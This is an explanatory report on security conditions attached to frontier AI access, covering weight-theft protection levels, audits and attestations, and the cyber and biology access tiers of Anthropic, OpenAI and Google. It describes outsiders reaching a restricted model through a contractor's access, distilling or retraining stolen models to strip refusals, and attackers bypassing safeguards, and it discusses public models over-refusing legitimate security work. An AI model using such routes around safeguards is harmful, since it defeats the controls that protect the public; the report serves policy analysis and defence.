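# Security standards as a condition of access to frontier AI

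## What is gated, what is protected and what is asked in return

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Most people who use one open an account, but that is no longer always enough to get the strongest models or the specialised chips that train and run them. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, reserve some of their models' abilities, especially in computer security, for customers who protect their logins and machines to a set standard. The US government has attached similar requirements to exports of advanced chips. These requirements are security conditions, which concern how well a user, host or developer protects its accounts, machines, staff or buildings, rather than who it is or what it wants to do.

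Whether a security condition does any good depends on what the recipient actually gets, and on who might misuse it.

### Weights, hosted access and computing power

The most complete form of access to a model is possession of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Whoever holds a copy can run the model without its developer. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, lists only two other things a thief would need: computing power and the model's architecture, which is the structure of the network before training. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from them anyway. The thief could then use the model without restrictions or monitoring. Running the model is also cheap. According to figures RAND cites, now two years old, GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running a model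 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

Hosted access gives away much less, because the customer uses the model through an app or a programming interface while the weights stay on the machines of the developer or a cloud company. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes AI software as both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use. Hosted access provides the tool and withholds the information. The developer can require users to log in, monitor what they do and shut out those who break the rules. It can also withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous, which would be impossible if other people had already copied the weights.

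This control can extend to every customer. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers in response to a US export directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI. Hosted access does not fully protect a model, because a customer can copy some of its abilities without taking the weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation.

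Access to computing power does not include a model. Its holder can train one, given data and expertise, or run weights obtained elsewhere. "Cloud access" can mean renting chips, on which a company can train or run a model of its choice, or paying for answers from a model such as Claude or GPT, on the developer's terms. US export law makes similar distinctions. The AI diffusion framework, an export rule of January 2025, had separate controls for chips, data-centre computing power and weights, according to *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a guide to the rule by the law firm Gibson Dunn. The law also treats buying chips differently from renting them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate the use of chips through the cloud, although the Commerce Department could write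 limits on such use into an export licence.

These controls can do little about a model whose developer has published the weights. RAND leaves such models out of its study because guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can download another, and the diffusion framework exempted them. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models, so gating a closed model probably delays access to a given ability by months rather than years.

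### What a gate can protect

A condition of access may be meant to protect the model's weights from theft, to keep a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it, or to protect a customer's own data and operations. All three are called security, but one protection can fail while another works.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and restricted it to a small group of companies. A handful of outsiders reportedly began using it the same day. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they got in partly through a contractor's access. Anthropic found no evidence of impact on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. If that is right, the outsiders gained the model's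 capability without stealing its weights. Anyone who did steal the weights would get the capability too, without the account bans and monitoring that run on the developer's servers, and could retrain the model until it no longer refused requests.

A sensitive workload is a customer's task that would cause serious harm if its data were exposed, its results altered or its operation interrupted, such as managing a hospital's patient records or a bank's search for holes in its own payment system. Measures that guard a capability can make such a workload less safe. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which loosens the model's limits on security work for approved customers, requires most of them to let the company retain their data so that it can look for misuse, but this also leaves a record of their weak points outside their own systems. The shutdown of June 2026 involved a similar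 trade-off, since a developer's power to cut off a misuser at once also lets it interrupt service for everyone who relies on the model.

### Access tiers and gated releases

Providers usually set up access tiers, each with its own entry conditions, to control which models or behaviours a user gets. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes three tiers. The lowest allows anonymous use, the middle requires users to register and identify themselves, and the highest admits only vetted organisations, whose activity the provider logs in full.

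A higher tier of access may bring the same model with fewer refusals rather than a more capable model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how to give defenders against cyberattacks better AI than attackers have, sketches such a scheme. Makers of operating systems and other central suppliers would get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms could use it to write a working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, but not a detailed plan for attacking a named target. Everyone else would get the model with ordinary safeguards.

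Unlike a tier, which can last indefinitely, a gated release is temporary. Selected users get the model first, and wider availability follows. The early precedent is GPT-2, a text generator. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI declined to publish the full version for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. Over nine months the company released larger and larger versions, shared the unreleased ones with research partners, and then published the full weights. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and more than five groups it had spoken with had replicated the model on their own.

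### Identity, use and security

A provider's conditions for access are of three kinds. Identity conditions concern who the applicant is, use conditions concern what the applicant will do with the model, and security conditions concern how well the applicant would protect the access once it had it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, separates the first two into a "user policy" and a "use case policy". For the user policy, it borrows from banks, which must check their customers' identity to hinder money laundering.

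Applicants to Anthropic's programme must prove their identity with a photo document, and organisations must also provide a business registration. Applicants describe their security work and how they will use the model. Organisations must also attest that they require more than a password for staff to log in and that they replace their API keys, the codes software uses to log in, at least every seven days.

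In practice these categories get mixed together. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests a "baseline security posture" as an entry requirement, which includes both moderate security maturity and a record free of malicious behaviour, though an organisation can have either without the other. Background checks on a customer's employees are harder to classify. They check identity, but the customer runs them on its own staff to keep out insiders who might abuse the access, so from the provider's side they are a security measure.

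The conditions also work at different times. An identity check happens when the customer applies, while a security condition makes it more likely that whoever is using the model six months later is still someone the provider approved.

### An honest hospital and a dishonest firm

Suppose a provider correctly judges a hospital's identity and purpose, and approves it to test its own network with a model that refuses less than the public version. Then an employee types a password into a fake login page, and a ransomware gang signs in as the hospital. The provider's checks don't stop the gang, because it is using an approved account.

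The argument for a security condition fits this case well:

1. Some people who would misuse the model cannot get approval in their own name.
2. They can get in through an approved customer, by stealing a password, a key or a device.
3. The required measures make the theft harder, or make the stolen item useful for less time.
4. So requiring those measures reduces misuse.

Premise 2 is plausible even without a long record of incidents. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that defenders who receive restricted capabilities become valuable targets themselves, and names credential theft as a risk that strong security reduces. The mechanism behind premise 3 is fairly simple. A phishing-resistant login, such as one using a physical security key, works only with the genuine site, so the password the employee gave away does not open the account. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and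 GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) required such logins for the company's most permissive models. Replacing access keys every seven days limits how long a stolen key works, but it helps less because a gang can still do a lot of damage in a week.

A registered security company could have physical login keys for all its staff, well-managed laptops and a filtered network, and still intend to break into other companies' systems for money. It would pass every security condition. Premise 1 is false for this company, because it was approved in its own name and has no need to steal anybody's password. Better login security would keep outsiders from using its account without stopping the company itself from misusing the model.

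Security conditions probably put off bad applicants who open throwaway accounts, because the conditions cost money and tie each account to a real organisation. The case that they deter a capable adversary is much weaker. RUSI cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that, by Anthropic's account, used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. A group with those resources could presumably afford security keys.

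To guard against a dishonest firm, a provider has to rely on identity and use conditions and on monitoring afterwards. These measures also have a weakness, because the same request can serve different purposes. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which may come from someone who wants to repair the code or from someone who wants to attack a system that runs it. To tell them apart, the provider would need to know whose system it is and whether the owner agreed to the test, and a login requirement does not establish either. The provider also cannot rely on the model's refusals alone, since the *International AI Safety Report* update found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

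The Mythos incident falls somewhere between the hospital and firm cases. The contractor had real credentials for some of Anthropic's systems, so a stricter login alone might not have kept the group out. Limits on what each credential opens would have been more relevant. Those are also security measures, but the developer and its suppliers are responsible for them.

### Conditions on the customer, the host and the developer

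A condition on the customer, such as the hospital's login rule, protects the use of a model but does almost nothing to protect the weights, because a customer using a hosted model never holds them.

The host runs the machines that hold the weights. It is sometimes the developer and often a cloud company, possibly in another country. A security condition on the host can protect the weights directly. Under the diffusion framework, as Gibson Dunn explains, companies from the United States and certain allied countries could send controlled weights abroad without an individual licence only if the receiving facility met set security standards. Data-centre operators in most other countries that wanted large numbers of chips faced requirements on physical security, personnel and supply chains. A rule of this kind would not have helped the hospital, because the gang could sign in with a stolen password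 however secure the data centre was.

RAND addresses its recommendations to developers, whose own staff and systems can reach the weights before any customer or outside host is involved. A typical control in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft set of controls against the most capable attackers, requires two authorised people to approve any operation on the weights, so that one bribed or careless employee cannot copy them alone. A provider can turn away a customer, and a government can refuse a host its chips, but the developer already has the model. Its security can therefore only be a condition of something else that another party can withhold, such as a government contract or an export licence.

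## What counts as a security standard, and who checks it

A security standard can name the attacker it is meant to stop, or it can list controls, which are specific measures such as encrypting stored files or making staff log in with a physical key. A list gives an inspector something definite to check, but an organisation can meet every item on it and still fail to stop the attacker that worries the company or government setting the condition.

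### RAND's five levels

RAND's scale for protecting model weights has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest attacker that the protection should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random in the hope of a hit | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept on servers and off laptops, physical login keys for sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
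| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, software that makes the weights usable but hard to copy, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, a ban on devices near the machines |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, buildings modelled on US facilities for classified work, testing and signing of all code that runs near the weights |

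The measures for SL5 come from the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which describes the attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The measures for the other levels come from RAND. Each RAND level includes everything required at the levels below it.

To decide which measures each security level requires, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff. With the experts' help, it scored each method from 1 to 5 by how feasible it was for each class of attacker. It then assigned the matching defence to the lowest level whose attacker could realistically use the method. Eight methods were probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a system needs defences against them only at SL4 or SL5.

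The lists for the top two levels are the least certain, because the experts agreed much less about what states can do than about what criminals can. RAND also warns that its scores may be too low, because most of the state operations its interviewees knew of had never become public.

RAND did not intend any of its lists to be a complete standard or a set of compliance rules. A company that says it has reached SL3 may mean that it has taken the listed measures, or only that it believes it could stop a criminal syndicate.

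The SL5 draft is an attempt to turn the top level into specific requirements. Its task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and has started with the parts that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It doesn't yet know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. In 2024, RAND considered it infeasible to protect models that interact with the internet against the most capable attackers, according to SecurityWeek.

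### Lists of controls

The best-known control standards predate frontier AI, and none of them defines success as stopping a particular attacker. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, sorts services into low, moderate and high impact by the harm a breach would do. FedRAMP High covers systems such as those that hold law enforcement or health records. ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, requires an organisation to assess its risks, choose controls to match and keep reviewing them. SOC 2 is a report by an outside accountant on whether a service company's controls meet criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants.

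One security manager found detailed rules easier to understand and follow, according to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how to make developers adopt security standards. But a security expert told the researchers that firms may treat such rules as a box-ticking exercise and assume they are secure once they have finished.

Suppose a developer sells its model to federal agencies through a cloud service with FedRAMP High authorisation, and an assessor finds every control in place there. The developer also keeps a copy of the weights on its own research machines, and a foreign intelligence service bribes an engineer to copy them. The assessor made no mistake, because the authorisation never covered those machines. Mitch and colleagues note that several frontier models, including Claude and GPT-4o, were available to agencies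 through approved clouds, which lets developers sell to the government without applying the full set of controls to their internal development systems.

Extending the assessment to the research machines would help, but it might not be enough. A rule to install software updates promptly doesn't protect against flaws that the software's maker hasn't discovered, and RAND advises developers from SL3 upwards to assume that attackers may know of such flaws. RAND also concludes that the security requirements for American critical infrastructure do not reliably keep foreign states out, citing a 2023 US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt it. This evidence concerns whole sectors rather than individual certified companies, but it suggests that compliance is a poor guide to safety from states.

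A standard can also specify both an attacker to defend against and a list of controls. RAND's SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171, the control list for US defence contractors, as one item among dozens. The SL5 draft is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a larger US government catalogue of controls, so that organisations already using it can see what else they would have to do.

### Attestation, certificate, audit and inspection

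The weakest form of proof is an attestation, an organisation's own signed statement that it meets a requirement. Attestations are cheap, which matters when a regulator has many organisations to oversee, such as the more than one million covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

Mitch and colleagues found two cases in which regulators relied on organisations' own assessments and then checked them. In the early years of HIPAA enforcement, the health department mainly used self-assessments. When it began to audit a sample of organisations, it found that noncompliance was widespread and that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some lacked multifactor login or did not adequately handle known flaws. It now requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment to win a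 contract. Even well-meaning organisations can misjudge their own security, so these findings do not necessarily mean that the organisations lied.

A certificate is an outside body's confirmation that an organisation meets a standard. A customer can check it quickly, but usually learns only that certain systems passed on a certain date. The certificate may also be wrong. In the payment card industry, independent researchers found that some scanning tools used to check companies' systems missed known flaws, and that some companies received certificates despite serious weaknesses.

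An outside audit report, such as a SOC 2 report, is more informative because it shows what the auditor examined and what failed. Accountants call a SOC 2 report an attestation report, although the opinion is the accountant's and not the company's. But audits take time and people. FedRAMP has struggled to keep up with applications, so some agencies have used cloud services it had not approved.

Government inspectors have powers that private auditors lack. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects power plants and can suspend or revoke an operator's licence. But inspectors' effectiveness depends on their budgets and the rules they enforce. The number of staff investigating HIPAA violations fell to 60 at one point while data breaches were rising sharply. A review found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. The government's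 legal authority to enforce its chemical plant security programme expired in 2023.

Documents and site visits can establish that controls exist, but finding out whether those controls would stop an attacker requires a test attack. RAND's measures for SL3 include attacks by an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. Even if that team fails to break in, an intelligence agency with far more people and time might still succeed, so a claim to have reached SL4 or SL5 is hard to test from the outside.

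The SL5 draft leaves open who should check compliance. It borrows many of its building rules from US facilities for classified information, but makes the company's own chief security officer or site security manager responsible for accrediting the site.

### Conditions on building and releasing a model

Some rules make a developer's security a condition of developing or releasing a model. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires signatories to protect unreleased weights. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, drew mainly on the code for its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The template lists encryption, limits on unmonitored staff access and measures against insiders, and sets SL3 as the goal for a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks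 by itself. METR notes that SL3 is its own example and that the code does not prescribe it.

In METR's template, the SL3 goal applies before the developer builds such a model, while identity checks on customers apply only before release. This order makes sense because a thief can take weights the company never meant to release. The security duty does not apply to a model if anyone can download a more capable one. Open-weight models follow closely behind the leading closed ones, so the duty may last only months for a given model.

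Developers' own policies differ. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one company that aims for security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks. The company specifies that it means RAND's goals, not the measures RAND lists. It accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model, although SL 2 is not designed to stop them. It argues that defenders could use AI to adapt after a theft, so stronger security would probably not be worth the harm to innovation.

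That argument depends on defenders adapting in time. It also doesn't explain why the company sets the same level for models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, where it says defences are hard to build and a leak could be highly damaging.

Anthropic's standards also tighten as its models become more dangerous. In May 2025 it activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections, after saying it could not rule out that its latest model might help someone develop biological weapons. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis of developers' security, finds a few measures associated with RAND's SL4 in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. One is a rule that lets machines run only approved programs. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its systems, but it enforces the limit through the network, whereas SL4 requires hardware enforcement. The analysis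 adds that Anthropic's published roadmap shows a gap between its current security and its goals for roughly the next year.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires additional safeguards during development once a model has reached, or seems likely to reach, "Critical" capability in a category of serious risk. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model to reach that level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the rating means that a suitably equipped model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop new attacks on them without anyone directing it.

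In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra had 29 hours to work on a widely used browser and produced an attack that could run code outside the browser's protective sandbox. Experts then noticed that the test version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. The experts supervised for safety but gave no technical hints.

Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI made the cautious choice and still rated the model Critical.

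In August, before the release, OpenAI paused reinforcement-learning training, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. It used the two-week pause to harden its research systems, Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* reports. It did this work because of a possible Critical rating and an earlier security incident involving the company Hugging Face.

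For Astra, OpenAI encrypted the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and tightened access to them. It isolated riskier research from the internet and other internal networks, and introduced monitoring that can alert staff to stop a task. It paused work that did not meet the new rules until the work complied.

An internal safety group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for release. Outsiders tested Astra's abilities and tried to get around its refusals, but those tests give little evidence about whether someone could steal the weights. The system card lists no RAND level, certificate or outside auditor for OpenAI's security controls. OpenAI's public assurance about the weights of its first Critical cyber model therefore amounts to an attestation.

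### What level the leading companies have reached

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at roughly SL3, which is enough to protect against criminal syndicates and insiders but not states. The paper made this judgement before Astra's release and cites no audit. In a separate study on protecting the research ideas behind models, RAND says only that most frontier developers might already be taking the measures required at the lower levels.

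Recent lapses give some reason to doubt that even SL3 is being met. Besides the Mythos incident of April 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists two at Anthropic in March. A misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos early, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. These lapses show that a company with strong security in one place can make basic mistakes in another. Neither involved stolen weights, which a company may guard much more closely than its website, so they don't show that Anthropic's protection of its weights fell short of SL3.

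The analysis argues that developers should aim for at least SL4 for internal models that are riskier than anything they have released. These include versions without safeguards, which staff use for testing. It also warns that proposals which ignore the burden on companies and their staff will lead to more inaction.

### Lessons from other industries

Mitch and colleagues studied seven US compliance regimes, in fields including nuclear power, chemicals, the electricity grid, health care and payment cards. In early 2025 they also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, relatively few of whom worked at AI companies at the time. Public data on security performance was too limited to show which regimes protected best. Their findings are mainly about what makes organisations comply, which is not quite the same as what keeps attackers out.

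The regimes that worked had clear requirements, independent checks, consequences for failure, and a body with enough authority and staff. Where one of these was weak, compliance suffered. For example, the electricity industry ran a voluntary scheme for years, and some companies did not fully follow it. In 2005 Congress gave the industry's standards body the power to penalise companies that did not comply.

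Requirements also had to suit the organisations they covered. A rule that every site with dangerous chemicals must have a fence makes little sense for a laboratory on an open university campus, where controlling the building's doors would work better. Letting each site choose its own measures avoids this problem, but then the site needs staff who can plan its security, and the regulator needs staff who can judge the plan. Small organisations often struggle with both detailed rules and flexible ones.

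Regulators usually gave an organisation a deadline to fix the problem before punishing it, and threatened fines, publicity or the loss of a benefit if it failed. Losing a benefit is the closest parallel to a condition on access to AI. A cloud company that breaks FedRAMP's rules can lose its authorisation, and therefore its federal customers. The threat works only if those customers are worth more to the company than the cost of complying.

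For AI developers, the study sets out four options and rates them:

| Option | Who must comply | Who checks | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set by law | All developers of high-risk models | Government inspectors and testers | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Outside assessors, under an extension of FedRAMP | Medium | Medium |
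| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Outside auditors and an industry committee | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | The companies themselves | Low | Low |

The legal option, which is the most detailed, would sort models by training computation. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to plan for attacks by states and undergo regular audits and government-run break-in tests, while developers of models below 10²³ could certify themselves. The required security would correspond roughly to SL3 and SL4. Training computation is easy to count but only a rough guide to danger, because a developer can use distillation to give a smaller model some of a larger one's abilities.

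The suggested fines start at $100,000, which would have little effect on OpenAI, valued at $852 billion in March 2026. Fines for critical violations start at $10 million, with perhaps $5 million more for each day the violation continues. The power to halt training or deployment until a developer fixes its security would probably matter more than the fines.

Mitch and colleagues think strict legal standards may be justified if frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and that lighter schemes may be enough if the risks are smaller. Authorisation for federal use would not need a new law, but its requirements could not be too strict, because developers could stop selling to the government.

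## Provider tiers: what a customer must secure to get a more permissive model

AI developers set security standards for their own customers without waiting for legal ones. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each ran a programme that relaxed a model's limits on security work for customers who met security conditions.

The versions of Claude that anyone can use block most cybersecurity work because security skills serve attackers as well as defenders, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). This also hinders legitimate security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

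### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program originally had one level of access. Under Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, customers could apply for help with tasks such as exploiting a vulnerability, but they could not get help with ransomware or mass data theft through an ordinary application.

On 6 October 2026 the company replaced that level with three tiers, each with the newest Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. A higher tier mainly changes which tasks the model will perform. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and the public model Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work.

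The tiers use some terms from the security trade. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system, and a red team is a group that does this by imitating real attackers. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Single sign-on gives staff one company login for many services. Anthropic sets these terms:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
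| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, detecting attacks, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests, imitating attackers, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
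| Login | Multifactor; phishing-resistant from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant, with single sign-on |
| API keys | New key at least every seven days; no long-lived keys from 15 December 2026 | New key at least every seven days | New key at least every seven days |
| Other controls | None listed | Company-domain accounts, company-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks | The same, plus managed devices with malware protection |
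| Evidence | Proof of identity or business registration, description of the work | The same, plus proof of the testing team's or firm's record | Proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Review | Two-day target | Two-week target | No target; reviewed with the US government |

The December change brings the login rule for Defense Access up to that of Red Team Access. It also affects software that uses the model, because Defense customers will no longer be able to use API keys in Claude Console, Anthropic's interface for developers. Customers on the two upper tiers already have to turn these keys off. Organisations that joined before October can keep using their existing models on their old terms, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's guide.

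Some activities remain off limits on every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and causing physical damage. By default, customers may use the access only for their own security work. A firm that wants to use it for clients needs separate approval for each service.

Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access "in depth in collaboration with the US government". Its guide does not explain what the government checks or whether it can veto an applicant. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier programme for giving Mythos to selected organisations, move into this tier and do not need new approval for current models.

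An applicant with excellent security can still fail, because Anthropic also considers the laws the applicant operates under and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, since they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or use them for another purpose.

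### A power company applies

Imagine a regional power company with twelve security staff, four of whom test its defences by attacking them.

The company first wants help analysing malware found on an office computer. This falls under Defense Access, which Anthropic recommends for most operators of critical infrastructure. An administrator applies once for the whole company, gives the company's registration details and proves their identity. The company attests that it uses multifactor login and replaces its API keys every week. Anthropic aims to answer within two days.

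The company's subscription affects how many accounts it has to protect. On a Team plan, every user gets the more permissive model, including people who don't work on security. On an Enterprise plan or through the Console, the administrator can limit access to the twelve people who need it. By 15 December, the company would have to introduce phishing-resistant logins and change any scripts that rely on API keys.

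Next, the four testers want to break into the company's office network as a criminal would, which requires Red Team Access. To show that the company has a security programme, they can cite an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 report or a security obligation that applies to the power sector. The company also names the team's leader, supplies its listing in a sector registry and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show that the testers are competent, for example with professional certifications or a redacted report of an earlier test.

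The extra controls could take more effort than the paperwork. The testers can no longer work from personal laptops, and the power company has to restrict their machines' outbound connections and run background checks. If the company relies on outside testers instead, the testing firm has to apply. The power company can use Defense Access while it waits for a decision.

Finally, the testers want to attack the systems that control the grid. To get Specialized Access, the company has to show that it is authorized to test these systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify. The company must then pass the joint review with the US government. Even if it does, the ban on physical damage applies, so the testers would probably have to try the most dangerous attacks on a replica.

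A company without such testers can instead turn to the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which Anthropic (2026) launched in October. The program provides models, on-site engineers and threat research to people who protect operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 as a pilot based on identity and trust. Researchers who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme. By April, participants included Bank of America, Cisco and Cloudflare, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026).

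In May OpenAI described three levels of access: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. It illustrated the differences with a known flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. A user asked for a working exploit of the flaw, with documentation. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused, and in some cases offered safer help such as a tool to check for affected versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

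The user then asked to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access refused and offered to check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to attack the site and collect the results, and tested it on a local server. The published example doesn't show the user proving that they owned the website or had its owner's permission, so the safeguard here was OpenAI's vetting of the customer.

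OpenAI made its login requirements stricter as it made its models more permissive. From 1 June 2026, individuals who used the most permissive models had to turn on Advanced Account Security, a set of stronger account protections. Organisations could instead attest that their single sign-on used phishing-resistant login. From 1 September, OpenAI required every individual member to use a hardware security key.

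In August OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. At launch, Blue removed the separate filters that screen cybersecurity requests to a general model, although the model could still refuse. Red added models specially trained for security work, which refuse less often. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often the models completed advanced attack tasks, such as getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available with Red, completed 95.0%.

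Red makes a very large difference for this kind of work, while Blue makes almost none. The test covered only high-risk requests, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with ordinary defence. On another test, which involved finding and reporting flaws, the Cyber model scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this to the Cyber model's reports sometimes being shorter and less detailed.

What each tier unlocks now depends on the model, as OpenAI sets out in its current guide:

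| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | No application needed | Individuals, companies and governments | Organisations only |
| Main uses | Secure coding, code review, patching | Malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws and patches | Advanced authorised security tests, controlled vulnerability research |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
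| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

A Blue customer who switches to one of the newest general models therefore gets the same safeguards as the public. Anthropic, by contrast, includes its newest models in every tier.

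OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* adds security conditions for Red. Customers must enforce single sign-on, and by default API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from approved IP addresses. Daybreak is also off until an administrator enables it for particular users or projects, so an attacker who steals the login of an employee without Daybreak access gets only the standard model.

### Google's programme and access for biologists

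Google began with a pilot in July 2026 that limited a security model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners (Google DeepMind, 2026). In September it launched the Fairwind Program around a newer model. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* reports more than 650 partners (Flynn, 2026).

The conditions in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* resemble those of the other two companies. Partners need phishing-resistant login for each user and may give access only to their own security teams. They must also track which employees have access and how they use it. Google checks an applicant's security history and ethical record.

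Biology raises a similar problem, since research that helps develop a vaccine can also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Fable 5 switches to a less capable model for some biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reported a change that cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. The change was meant mostly to help with everyday health and educational questions. Professional biology and drug development remained blocked on Fable models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. The company has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, where researchers can apply to use Mythos.

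OpenAI's biology conditions focus on people inside the customer's organisation. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires customers to warrant that they have channels for reporting misconduct, that they review who has access, and that a named person is responsible for insider threats. They must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect unauthorised access or misuse. A customer that breaks the terms can lose access without a refund and may have to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim.

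This emphasis suits the risk, because a laboratory employee who wants to misuse the model already has a valid login. But the terms do not specify a login method, so they leave more to the customer's judgement than the cybersecurity programmes do. OpenAI also has a special access programme for selected institutions, for which it considers biosafety and security controls, according to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*.

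### What the login rules stop

Ordinary multifactor login requires a password and a second proof of identity, often a code sent to a phone. Google Cloud, explaining its own requirement, notes that a thief who has only the password still needs the second factor. But if an employee types both into a fake page, the attacker can enter them on the real site before the code expires. Yubico, which sells physical login keys, warns that attackers can easily intercept or bypass text-message codes and approval prompts.

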